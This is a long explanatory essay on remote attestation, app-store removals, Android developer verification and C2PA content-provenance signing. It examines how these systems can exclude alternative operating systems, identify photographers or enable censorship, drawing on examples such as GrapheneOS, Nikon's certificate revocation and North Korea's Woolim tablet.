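To get Google's certification, a device must pass hundreds of compatibility tests and ship with Google's anti-malware features. By default, developers learn only whether a phone has device integrity, and must opt in to see the other two levels. A developer who keeps the default and rejects phones that fail therefore excludes GrapheneOS, perhaps without having heard of it.

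Google decides what the Play Integrity verdict measures, and developers choose how their apps respond to it. Google accurately says that Play Integrity itself blocks no one, and some developers only ask less trusted devices for extra verification. But under Google's criteria, a phone that has gone years without security updates can still pass the device integrity check, while a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS cannot.

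Apple's equivalent is App Attest. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes how an app asks the device to create a key pair, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The developer's server checks this certificate against Apple's root and confirms that it contains the server's challenge. The app then signs important requests with the key, and the server detects copied requests by checking that a counter rises with each signature. iPhone owners cannot install another operating system, so App Attest excludes few people for running one. Mac owners have more freedom, and Apple tells developers to trust a Mac's key only if two of the computer's protections are fully switched on.

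### What happens to people who run other systems

In 2026 GrapheneOS users found that the Volkswagen app no longer let them control their cars. Volkswagen's support staff replied that the app needed "certified Android standards", according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Horne (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that in August the GrapheneOS project accused the banking app Revolut of deliberately shutting out GrapheneOS users on security grounds while still supporting Android 9, released in 2018.

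In October, users of ASN Bank in the Netherlands reported that its app still opened on GrapheneOS but sometimes refused payments through Wero, the European system that is replacing the Dutch payment method iDEAL. The anoni.net community's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) found no public announcement from the bank, so the evidence consists of users' accounts and the replies they posted. The longer Chinese version, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), summarises those replies. The bank wrote that alternative systems bypass or replace built-in protections. Wero's operator, the European Payments Initiative, wrote that Android's own hardware attestation can show that a key is in protected hardware, but not that the app and the operating system are intact.

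The operator seems to be wrong about the operating system. Google describes the same hardware attestation as a strong signal of whether the phone started up intact. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains that the signed report contains a fingerprint of the key that signed the system and the identity of the app that asked for the report. A bank could therefore accept GrapheneOS without asking Google by adding the fingerprints the project publishes for 21 Pixel models to its list. Users say that the apps of two other banks, Triodos and N26, can make Wero payments on GrapheneOS. If so, Wero can work without excluding GrapheneOS.

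To accept GrapheneOS, a bank would have to write and maintain its own checks, and it may see little reason to do so for a small group of customers. GrapheneOS therefore goes too far when it concludes that apps exclude it only because it does not license Google's apps, and that they are enforcing Google's business interests. Google does not have the same excuse for keeping GrapheneOS out of its own payment app, Google Wallet. Keverenge (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that about 35% of GrapheneOS users are in North America, where they have few other ways to pay by tapping a phone.

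Attestation matters more when a government requires it. In February 2025, users asked the developers of the EU's Digital Identity Wallet to remove Google's Play Integrity check because it shut them out of their digital government documents. The EU's age-verification app drew the same complaint that July. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) reported that one of the app's maintainers confirmed in August 2026 that attestation tied to hardware was mandatory. The aim is to stop people from copying a proof of age to someone else's phone. That requires a key that cannot leave the hardware, but it does not obviously require Google to approve the operating system.

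Lämmerhirt of Waag, a Dutch research institute, argues that these checks make European society dependent on private companies (quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *European digital ID wallets are a gift to Google and Apple*). The checks could also give the US government leverage. GlobalSign revoked Russian certificates to comply with sanctions law, and Google and Apple must also obey US orders. If they had to withhold the results of these checks, a wallet that needs those results to open could stop working.

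### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would extend this kind of check to websites. A site would request a verdict on the device and browser, and the browser would pass the request to an attester such as Google Play. The attester would sign the verdict, and the site would decide how to use it. The engineers wanted to help sites tell people from bots, detect fake ad views and catch cheats in online games.

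Mozilla formally opposed the idea, arguing that the web should work for people whatever browser or device they choose. The makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers also objected. New browsers would have been hurt most, since a site has no reason to accept a browser that hardly anyone uses yet. Many people also feared that sites would use the verdicts against ad blockers. The engineers said they did not want to interfere with browser extensions, but a site could have accepted only browsers that do not allow extensions.

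The engineers had seen the danger of exclusion and were considering a safeguard called the holdback, in which browsers would deliberately send no verdict in a small, randomly chosen share of cases. If the share were 5%, a shop that refused every visitor without a verdict would lose one genuine customer in 20, which would discourage it from doing so. An advertiser could still use the verdicts to detect fraud, because if 40% of the visitors to a page had no verdict, most of those visitors would probably be bots. But the holdback would have been easy to remove later, and sites that wanted to exclude bots completely would have pressed for that.

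Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 in favour of a narrower check for web content inside Android apps. Apple had released a related system for its own devices the year before, with much less protest. Apple's system gives websites an anonymous token that mainly saves users from solving a puzzle to prove they are human. GrapheneOS says, in a post collected by Tsai (2026) in *Attestation News*, that Google intends to bring attestation to the web in the same way.

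### What attestation is good for

Attestation can help companies prevent fraud. Google (2025) tells developers that its verdicts can reveal altered apps, simulated phones and users who never paid. Some criminals run thousands of simulated phones to create fake accounts, and a server that sees only network traffic may not be able to distinguish these from customers' phones. Requiring a signature from a real phone's hardware makes each fake account more expensive to create.

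Remote attestation helps less against malware on a customer's own computer. McCune, Perrig and colleagues pointed out in *Turtles All The Way Down* that a bank can refuse to deal with the machine but cannot safely tell the customer why. The malware controls the screen, so it can announce that the check succeeded and show a fake login page. They suggested giving users a small USB device that checks the computer and lights up green or red, so that only the user would need to see the result. They left open how the device would learn which software is good.

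Users can also demand attestation from a company. Before the messaging app Signal sends a user's contacts to its server to find out who else has Signal, it uses attestation to check that the server is running the published program, which does not keep the list. Apple's cloud service for AI requests works on the same principle, and some AI chips can also produce attestation reports. Attestation lets users check promises that they would otherwise have to trust the company to keep. They still have to trust the maker of the server's chip, and most people rely on the app to make the check for them.

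### The EFF's objection and the owner override

Schoen made the main argument against attestation in 2004, in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, a response to the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. Schoen argued that computer owners had always benefited from other people's uncertainty about what their machines were running. A company could not tell whether a customer was using its program or a compatible one, or whether the computer was real or simulated. Attestation would end this uncertainty and let companies punish customers for using software the companies disliked. The technology would not limit what companies demanded, since any rule can be called a security policy.

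Schoen thought attestation could shut out competitors even if nobody intended it to. Before a verifier accepts a new system, someone has to pay to find out whether it is safe, and that money goes first to the systems most people use. Apps then work badly on the other systems, which lose more users. In the past, a small project could solve compatibility problems itself. Samba's developers studied how Windows computers shared files and wrote a free program that could share files with them, without needing anything from Microsoft. If Windows had required attestation, the program would have been useless until Microsoft approved it.

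This prediction has held up well. Wero's operator told a customer that it was focusing on the most widely used platforms and that this might exclude people who preferred others. Schoen also doubted the group's claim that a bank that did not insist on attestation "might not stay solvent for long", since no bank insisted on it at the time. Twenty-two years later, users report that some banks still do not require a verdict from Google.

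Schoen proposed letting a computer's owner override the report by telling the chip to sign whatever values the owner chose. The bank could not tell the difference. An attestation would then show that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge. A company could still use it to look for malware on its own laptops, and a bank could still detect an infection the customer did not know about. But no one could use it to learn what the owner wanted to hide, so demanding a particular operating system would be pointless.

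The override makes attestation useless when the suspect is the device's owner. A fraudster with a thousand phones, a player who cheats and a teenager with a borrowed proof of age all own their devices, so they could use it. Members of the Trusted Computing Group raised a similar objection for businesses, since one company may need assurance that another will protect its secrets. Schoen offered an alternative for such cases, a signature that takes the verifier a lot of computing to check. This would be practical between two companies but not for a service with millions of customers.

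The industry did not adopt the override. It would do serious harm in payments and identity cards, because some owners commit fraud and scammers can talk honest owners into using it. A smaller step would be for banks and other services to accept several independent lists of approved systems. Customers would still be unable to lie to a bank about what software their devices run, but Google would no longer be the only one to decide which Android systems are safe.

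### Messages that no one can deny

Attestation can also harm people who never agreed to it. Suppose a source in a ministry writes to a journalist on Signal. The journalist's phone uses a secret shared by both phones to verify that the message came from the source's key, so the journalist could have forged the same message. If someone later publishes the conversation, the source can deny writing it because the file doesn't prove who wrote it, a property cryptographers call deniability.

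In *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation*, Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019) showed how attestation can undermine a source's ability to deny having sent messages to a journalist. An intruder breaks into the journalist's device and installs an altered messaging program that uses the protected part of the processor. This part receives the messages and signs a statement that a particular program, running without interference, received them authenticated with the source's key. Anyone who trusts the processor's manufacturer can check the statement. The source notices nothing because the conversation runs as usual.

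They built a working version with Signal and SGX, Intel's technology for isolating programs. They also proved that the method can work, without the sender noticing, against any messaging system that authenticates senders and does not itself use protected hardware. The journalist's device can partly defend against this by attesting to the source that the message keys also exist outside the protected area, where someone could have used them to forge messages. This stops an intruder who can only change software, but the only defence against one who can add hardware to the device is for the messaging system to stop authenticating senders altogether.

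Hostile intelligence agencies gain the most from this, because people have good reason to doubt the documents they leak. An agency that hacked a journalist could publish the conversation with proof that it is genuine, from a chip maker that even the agency's enemies trust. Less may change for a dissident facing the police at home, because police and courts often believe a screenshot, and a government that arrests people for their messages seldom needs mathematical proof. Intel has also dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors, which makes this version of the attack harder to repeat on a new laptop.

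The proof is only as reliable as the manufacturer's control over its signing keys. Someone who stole the keys, or a government that could compel the manufacturer to sign, could fabricate a conversation, and the source would find it much harder to deny than an ordinary forgery.

### Governments and app stores

Governments have so far made more use of app signing than of attestation. In most countries, ordinary iPhone users can install apps only from Apple's store. If Apple removes an app, people who already have it can usually keep it, but it stops getting updates and nobody new can install it.

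China has used this power the most. Apple told two US senators it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017 to comply with a law requiring VPN services to be licensed. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads after China's internet regulator cited national security, and Signal and Telegram disappeared from the store at about the same time. The regulator could already block these services on the network, but people used VPNs to get around the blocks. Removing both the VPN apps and the services' own apps from the store made this much harder.

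In Russia, Apple and Google removed a voting guide by supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny in September 2021, on the first day of parliamentary elections. Both companies had resisted for weeks, but apparently gave in because officials had threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. In July 2024, Apple also removed about 25 VPN apps at the demand of Russia's communications regulator.

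The United States government has had apps removed from app stores both with a law and without one. In 2024 Congress forbade app stores to distribute TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025 and restored it in February, after the attorney general assured them that they would not be punished. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, at the attorney general's demand. The government said that the app endangered officers, and its developer said that it was protected speech. TikTok argued its case in two courts before the stores removed it, but no court heard ICEBlock's developer before Apple removed the app.

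### Identity checks for Android developers

Android users have been able to get around such removals by sideloading apps, which means installing them from a file or a website instead of a large store. Google is now requiring developers to prove their identity and register their apps with it, even if they never use its store. A service on the phone then checks whether an app belongs to a verified developer, as TechRepublic's *Google Confirms Timeline for Android Developer Verification* explains.

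Android's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will apply worldwide from January 2027, first in seven stores and over the following months to every source, including sideloaded files. Google says that apps already registered account for over 99% of Android installations. Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and the government ID if they share an app with no more than 50 devices.

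Google will still let people install unregistered apps through what it calls an advanced flow, which takes several steps and a 24-hour wait, according to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. Keep Android Open, a campaign against Google's registration rule, therefore exaggerates when it warns that Google will block every such app "with no opt-out". The wait is a sensible defense against telephone scammers, who depend on the victim acting at once, but it would also stop someone from installing an unregistered VPN on the evening that the government blocks the news.

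Google's *Android developer verification* supports the rule with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That finding justifies caution with sideloaded apps, but it does not show how much malware an identity check would prevent, because criminals can use stolen documents or pay someone else to register.

Under the change, Google will know the legal names of people who make apps outside its store, including tools for evading censorship, and a state with power over Google could demand those names. The state could also demand that Google cancel a registration, which would make an app hard to install from anywhere, not just from Google Play. No government is known to have made either demand. A developer who fears this can stay unregistered, but will lose users who will not wait a day to install the app.

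The rule applies only to Android devices that Google has certified, so people can avoid it by installing GrapheneOS. But the phone then fails Google's device integrity check, and its owner may no longer be able to use it to pay in a shop or open a government identity wallet.

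## Signed photographs and video, and laws that require provenance

Some phones and cameras sign the pictures they take as well as reports about their own software. Google's Pixel phones and certain cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony do this, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach similar signatures to images their AI systems generate. All of these companies use the C2PA standard. A reader can use the signature to learn which device or program made a picture, but a government might use it to find the photographer, or order platforms to reject unsigned pictures.

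### How a camera signs a picture

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest with a C2PA camera, crops it on a laptop and sends it to a newspaper.

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. They can include its make and model, the time, the GPS position, and whether the picture came from a lens or an AI system.
2. The camera hashes the picture and adds the hash to the assertions. This hash, known as a hard binding, ties the statements to one particular file.
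3. The camera gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. It attaches the certificate that a CA issued for that key, in the same format as a website's certificate. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which usually sits inside the image file.
4. If it is online, the camera can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed record of the time.
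5. When the photographer crops the picture, the editing program records the crop in a new manifest, signs it with the program's own key and keeps the old manifest.
6. The newspaper's checking tool hashes the picture again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It checks the signatures, then tests whether the signer's certificate leads to a root on the C2PA trust list.

The tool then gives the manifest one of three grades, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a study by the US research group World Privacy Forum. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the standard's format, valid if the hashes and signatures also match, and trusted if the certificate also leads to a root on the list. A freelancer who writes their own signing program can therefore make a valid manifest, but not a trusted one.

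The hard binding does not cover the whole file. The manifest is inside the file, so the hash cannot cover it, and the standard lets the signer exclude a range of the file from the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that a checking tool will not detect changes to other information in that range. The paper also criticizes promoters of C2PA for sometimes presenting it as a test of authenticity, which it was never designed to be.

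Even a perfect binding would show only which tool made a file and how it changed. The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that used C2PA to help check a video and announced that the video was verified. The company later had to issue a correction because a social media user had spliced in older, unrelated footage.

### What a viewer sees

Most people do not see C2PA information, because browsers do not display it unless the user installs an extension. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" symbol on signed pictures, and clicking it shows the tool that made the picture and the owner of the certificate. But LinkedIn strips the manifest from the copy it displays, so the reader cannot check that copy with another tool.

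*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload methods also remove the manifest. A publisher can keep a copy of the manifest in an online registry and link the picture to that copy with an invisible watermark. IPTC warns that watermarks sometimes fail to match, or match the wrong file.

If the signer is not on the trust list, the viewer may get a warning. C2PA's public checking tool, Verify, shows the names of signers it recognizes and a different message for the rest. The World Privacy Forum found that the coalition's design guidance suggested marking an unlisted signer's step in a picture's history as "invalid" and telling the viewer that "something unknown or untrusted happened". The guidance used this label both for files that someone had maliciously altered and for files from a signer without an accepted certificate, so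 an honest photographer with the wrong certificate would look the same as a forger. A researcher who had used C2PA on an election observation mission feared that such warnings would make people distrust genuine pictures.

### Who keeps the list

Ten organisations sit on C2PA's steering committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. Seven are American. More than 400 other organisations are ordinary members. The committee governs the trust list and the conformance programme, which decides whose products may sign, and a task force runs the programme day to day, according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). That document summarises a talk by Scott Perry, the programme's administrator.

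An organisation does not have to join the coalition to sign pictures, but its product has to pass the C2PA conformance programme. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the CA SSL.com, describes the steps. The applicant signs a legal agreement with C2PA, shows that the product follows the standard, and explains how it creates and protects its keys. A successful applicant receives a letter from C2PA and takes it to a CA on the trust list. The CA, which may not issue a certificate without the letter, confirms that the organisation legally exists and then issues one.

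C2PA approves both the CAs and the products that sign, which gives it more control than the browsers' root programs have. Mozilla, for example, decides which CAs Firefox trusts, but it does not approve each website before a CA can issue it a certificate.

The checks were light at first. When the programme opened in June 2025, C2PA accepted applicants' own statements that they met the requirements, and Perry said that it had no mechanism yet for holding them to the standard. It plans to require independent checks later. Products can qualify at two levels of security, and Google's Pixel 10 was the first to reach the higher one, Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports. (Adobe founded the Initiative in 2019 to promote provenance technology, and it now promotes the C2PA standard.)

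Under the current rules, the camera or program signs the manifest, and a person or publisher who wants to be named adds a separate identity statement with a second certificate. Checking tools need another list to judge these certificates. IPTC keeps one for news organisations, the Verified News Publishers List, which every compliant tool must support. IPTC says that being listed implies nothing about the quality or truth of a publisher's work, but it approves each application, so an industry body decides who counts as a news publisher. The certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, which is a greater burden for a village news site than for a national broadcaster.

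Before the programme existed, C2PA kept an interim trust list, and the World Privacy Forum found no public account of who got onto it or why. C2PA froze this list on 1 January 2026. Devices with certificates from the list can keep signing until those certificates expire, and pictures they sign before then remain valid under the old rules, but checking tools that still accept the list must distinguish these pictures from those of approved products. Early that year, Verify still relied on the frozen list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. An older camera's signature can therefore lose its trusted status through no fault of the camera's owner or maker.

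### Nikon revokes its cameras' certificates

Nikon introduced C2PA signing on its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer, showed that the camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that he exploited the camera's multiple exposure function, which lays one picture over another. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service.

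Later that month Nikon emailed the customers who had registered for the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) both quote the message. Nikon said it would stop issuing certificates and confirmed it would revoke every one it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. This was reasonable, because a signature from the camera no longer showed that the camera had taken the picture. But it also meant that Nikon no longer vouched for genuine pictures photographers had already taken.

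Time stamps are meant to limit this kind of damage. If a time stamp shows that a camera signed a picture before the revocation, a checking tool can still accept the picture. That works well when a thief steals a key on a known date. But Nikon's fault was present from the first day of the service, so a forgery could have an early time stamp too. Rejecting every picture from those weeks would be unfair to honest photographers, but accepting them all would let the forgeries through. Nikon controls the revocation but not the tools, so the same picture may pass one check and fail another.

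Nikon revoked the certificates for a technical reason and treated all its customers alike. A company that issues certificates to registered customers could also revoke one photographer's certificate, at a government's request or to avoid trouble. There is no sign that any camera maker has done so.

### The coalition's own list of harms

In its *Harm, Misuse, and Abuse Assessment*, C2PA (2024) considered the possibility that a country's laws would use its own standard to enforce journalists' identity, and rated this harm high in severity and moderate in likelihood. It rated two other harms high on every scale. One is that people come to disbelieve genuine pictures because they have no signature. The other is that the public learns to trust only large media companies, which can afford to sign their pictures when small outlets and citizen journalists cannot.

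Some supporters of the standard want a missing signature to arouse suspicion. IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA data will one day be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. At present, a missing signature means almost nothing, because few cameras sign their pictures and most platforms strip the signatures. If signing became normal, IPTC's hope would be more reasonable, but so would the coalition's fear for people who cannot sign or are afraid to.

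In a passage that the World Privacy Forum quotes, the coalition also notes that some governments may issue digital certificates to all their citizens. People could use these certificates to sign manifests, and a government could use them "to enforce suppression of speech or to persecute journalists".

### How a signature can identify a photographer

Early versions of the standard had a place in the manifest for the people who made a picture. C2PA removed it in January 2024, partly to protect creators at risk. A month later a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, formed to write rules for adding identity back. Under those rules, according to the World Privacy Forum, a company called an identity claims aggregator collects and verifies proofs of who someone is, such as a driving licence or a social media account. When that person makes a picture, the aggregator issues a credential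 that ties the verified identity to the file. Including identity is therefore optional, but the tools for adding it exist, and the aggregator has records that a government could demand.

A manifest can identify someone even if it contains no name. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that a CA can always recognise a certificate it issued. Anyone else can see that two pictures came from the same signer if both have the same certificate. Google's Pixel 10 prevents this by using a new certificate for each picture. The CA can still recognise every certificate, and whether it can identify the signer depends on the records it keeps.

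Better cryptography could solve most of this. Paquin built a prototype that replaces the certificate with a zero-knowledge proof, a way of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proof shows that the picture is unchanged and that the signer had a valid certificate from a trusted CA, without revealing which certificate. Current checking tools cannot read the result. Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, says that nobody can have "both complete anonymity and verified authenticity". He is right if the viewer wants to know who took the picture, but too pessimistic if authenticity means only that some approved camera signed it.

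### WITNESS's scenarios

In July 2026, the human rights group WITNESS, a C2PA member whose work informed the harm assessment, published a longer analysis, *Reclaiming trust together*. It contains seven invented scenarios and groups the dangers into regulatory misuse, capture of the system's architecture, and failures of implementation. WITNESS says that about thirty experts reviewed the work.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name, email address and country. By default the software attaches these details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in a panel she has never opened. When she tries to send a clip of a labour dispute anonymously to a press freedom organisation, the file includes her name.

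In another scenario, a human rights group that documents war crimes removes its name from footage shot in a conflict zone but signs its work from safer places as usual. Both sets of files show the same unusual signing tool. A hostile government compares them, notices that hardly anyone else in the region uses the tool, and works out who filmed the crimes.

WITNESS also warns of a privacy risk to readers. A checking tool may contact an outside server to look up a certificate or fetch a manifest, and the server can then record who checked which picture, when and from where. A reader who checks whether a picture of a massacre is genuine might leave a record of their interest in it.

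WITNESS presents these scenarios as hypothetical. The filmmaker's accident is similar to an old one, in which people publish photographs without realising that the files contain their location. A sensible default setting would prevent it. The human rights group's problem is harder, because its staff made no mistake with the secret footage. They would be safer with a tool that millions of people use, which is a reason to prefer signing on ordinary phones to specialised software.

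Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent and trademark attorneys, describes another scenario, in which a government denies someone a role in verifying online content because it objects to that person's politics. The danger here comes from control of the list, so better privacy settings would not help.

### Whether the safeguards survive a mandate

C2PA addresses these worries by making signing optional, not requiring anyone to reveal an identity, and letting users redact sensitive information. WITNESS's *Harms modelling in the C2PA* presents the last two as guiding principles of the system. These safeguards are good where people use the system voluntarily, but a law could override all three.

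The coalition's guidance is that product makers should get a creator's consent before collecting data, and its conformance agreements now give it contracts with those makers. But a company that sells cameras in a country has to obey that country's law, even when the law conflicts with the contract. A government could also force journalists to sign their work, without making signing compulsory for everyone, by ordering platforms to reject unsigned news video.

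The WITNESS report, as quoted by Techdirt, describes a government that makes journalists register with a national authority before their work can have verified credentials. Such a law "would require no modification to the specifications whatsoever", because the identity statement already exists and has legitimate uses. C2PA could refuse to add the national authority to its list of trusted authorities, much as Mozilla refused Kazakhstan's root certificate, but the state could then tell local platforms to use a different list. Browser makers had more power over Kazakhstan because their software checked certificates on the user's own device.

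Redaction is an even weaker safeguard. A user can remove the GPS position from a manifest, but not the record of edits such as crops. The new manifest must record that a redaction took place, and usually shows what kind of information is missing. According to the standard, as quoted by the World Privacy Forum, this lets "both humans and machines" apply rules about whether the removal was acceptable. A platform could therefore be told to accept manifests with a missing location and reject those with a missing name. A registry may also still hold copies of the original manifest.

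Many tools do not support redaction properly, so IPTC advises publishers to strip every manifest from a picture before publication and attach a new one in the publisher's name. The source then has to trust the newspaper, but does not have to appear in the file. This works only while newspapers are allowed to publish without naming their sources to the state and someone the state accepts is willing to sign.

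C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* also raises the idea of lobbying for laws that avoid such misuse. This is sensible because the protection has to come from the law, but technology companies are likely to have the least influence on the governments that worry WITNESS most.

### What four laws put into a file

China, the European Union, California and India have made rules about provenance, mainly for content that AI systems generate or alter. The rules differ in what information a file must contain and in how easily someone can trace that information to a person.

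| | What the law requires | Does it identify a person? |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | A visible or audible label on AI content, and metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number | Not in the file, but the provider may be able to match the number to an account |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026 | A machine-readable mark showing that AI made or altered the content, and a visible disclosure for deepfakes | No |
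| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | Hidden data in AI images, video and audio with the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier | No; the detection tool that providers must offer may not reveal personal data |
| India's 2026 amendment to its IT rules | A prominent label on AI content and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the service that made it | Not in the file, but services must warn users that a victim of unlawful content may learn their identity |

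None of these laws requires a C2PA signature or a photographer's name in a photograph. China comes closest to a system that can trace authors. A platform that finds the hidden metadata has to label the content and add its own name and a number, so the file may record which platforms it has passed through as well as where it came from. A user can ask the AI provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Chinese internet services already have to verify their users' real identities. The police could therefore use the number in the file to find the provider, and the provider's records to identify a person.

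The measures may add little to the Chinese state's power over people who post on domestic platforms, because the state can already ask the platform who posted something. The metadata matters more once a file leaves the platform where it first appeared.

India also forbids services from letting users remove the label or metadata. Large social media platforms there must ask users, before publishing their posts, to declare whether the content is synthetic, and must use technical means to check the answer. This is close to a condition of publication, but a user who truthfully declares that a photograph is real can post it without a signature.

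California's law is the most protective of personal data and the only one of the four that extends to ordinary photographs. Manufacturers of phones and cameras produced for sale in the state from 2028 must let users embed the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time in their pictures, and this option must be on by default. From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. Platforms' stripping of this data has annoyed the standard's supporters, but it has also protected careless users like WITNESS's filmmaker, whose name could now stay attached to a clip she posts on a large platform.

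The EU leaves most technical choices to a code of practice, which recommends watermarks alongside metadata, according to IPTC. United Nations University notes that the code excludes text shorter than 200 tokens (pieces of words). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* explains that the duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest does not apply if a human has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

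The risk in Techdirt's warning about journalists "who never touched AI" is therefore indirect. Article 50 does not make a filmmaker sign footage from an ordinary camera. But software companies that add C2PA to comply with the law may switch it on for everything, and a later government could add an identity requirement to a system that people already use. Regulators could address the companies' product design now, but an identity requirement would take a new law.

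### North Korea's tablets

The strictest known system of file signatures is in North Korea. Security researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess worked with a colleague to examine a North Korean tablet called Woolim, which runs a modified version of Android. The tablet opens a file only if the file has one of two signatures, according to Insinuator's *Woolim lifting the fog on DPRK's latest tablet PC* (2016).

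The first, NATISIGN, marks files the government has approved. The government signs each file with a 2,048-bit RSA key, and every tablet contains the matching public key. According to the slides of a later talk, TROOPERS's *Exploring North Korea's Surveillance Technology* (2017), the tablet's software also disguises part of the procedure, probably to make it harder to sign files by hand.

The second, SELFSIGN, lets people open files they made themselves, such as photographs from the tablet's camera. The tablet creates this signature with its own stored identity, so other tablets will not accept it.

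The tablet opens only photographs and videos that the government has signed or that the tablet itself made. A South Korean film smuggled in on a memory card therefore does not open. A friend's holiday photographs do not open either, because they have the signature of the friend's tablet. The owner could try to install a viewer that ignores signatures, but the program that installs apps checks signatures too.

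In principle, an app that didn't check for a signature could open an unsigned file. The slides list the file browser, photo gallery, music player, PDF viewer and text editor among the apps that do check. The researchers thought an ordinary user had very little chance of getting around the restrictions, because the whole system was locked down. The lockdown matters as much as the signatures, because if owners could install any software, somebody could write a viewer that opened unsigned files and they could use that instead.

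The tablet also records which apps and web pages its owner opens. The owner can view the record but cannot delete it, which Grunow and Schiess interpreted as a deliberate message that the state is watching.

The team had earlier studied Red Star, North Korea's operating system for computers, which relied more on tracing. It added a hidden mark to a file each time someone opened it, so that anyone with the final copy could see how it had passed from person to person. This could help the police find out who had shared a forbidden film. The tablet instead stops its owner from watching such a film. 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017) points out that hidden marks are of limited use on the tablet because people cannot share files directly.

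North Korean phones have a similar signature system. *Project Reveal*, by Williams and Schiess, describes it along with Trace Viewer, a program that shows owners a record of what they have done. The signature system does not control foreign devices smuggled into the country, but it means the censor does not have to find and ban each foreign film.

### The difference between a label and a permit

The cryptography in a Woolim tablet is similar to that in a Nikon camera, but the software responds differently when a signature is missing or the signer is not on the approved list.

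A label serves only as information if people can still post and open unlabeled files and judge them for themselves. A signature becomes a condition of publishing if platforms reject unsigned files, and a condition of viewing if devices block them. Both are forms of default refusal. Platforms can also accept unsigned pictures but show them to far fewer people, which the photographer may find hard to distinguish from a ban.

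Whether a file names its author is separate from whether a device will open it. A label can identify who took a picture without stopping anyone from seeing it. If a device requires a permit, it can block every picture that lacks one, even when the permits are anonymous. A state that only has labels must find a picture before it can suppress it, whereas a Woolim tablet won't open a picture of a protest without a permit, even if no censor has ever seen the picture.

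## The argument that authenticity systems become censorship tools

North Korea built its tablets to block files without an approved signature. Some critics of signing fear that other countries could end up with something similar even if nobody plans it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nearly everything that people publish, open or run comes to have a signature.
2. Platforms, networks or devices then adopt default refusal and block whatever lacks a valid signature.
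3. A state can control the key holders or the list keeper.
4. Signatures can lead back to the people who made them.
5. People have no practical way to use anything else.

If all five hold, the state can decide in advance what people publish, see or run.

### Anderson and Walker

The argument dates from the early 2000s, when the computer industry was developing what it called trusted computing. The two best-known efforts were a Microsoft operating system project, first called Palladium, and a hardware specification from an industry consortium (EFF, *Trusted Computing*, 2003).

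In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), a later version of his *TCPA / Palladium FAQ* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson described how media companies could fight piracy by having every trusted computer download a blacklist and refuse the files on it. He expected courts and governments to extend the blacklist step by step. The police would first use it against a pornographic picture of a child or a manual for sabotaging railway signals. Litigants in libel and copyright cases would follow, and eventually a dictator's secret police would use it to delete everything a dissident had ever written, including her tax return. Owners could switch the technology off, but they would lose access to their protected files and bank accounts. Anderson thought the consequences of switching it off might be "simply intolerable" by 2008.

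John Walker, a programmer, described a more complete system in *The Digital Imprimatur* (2003). (An imprimatur was the licence that church or state once gave for printing a book.) In Walker's system, nobody can go online without a personal certificate. To publish a web page, the author sends its address and this certificate to a document registry, which downloads the page and signs it. Networks do not carry unsigned pages, and computers do not open them. The registry can compare each page with profiles of prohibited content before signing. If a court later orders it to revoke the signature, existing copies stop opening on every computer that goes online.

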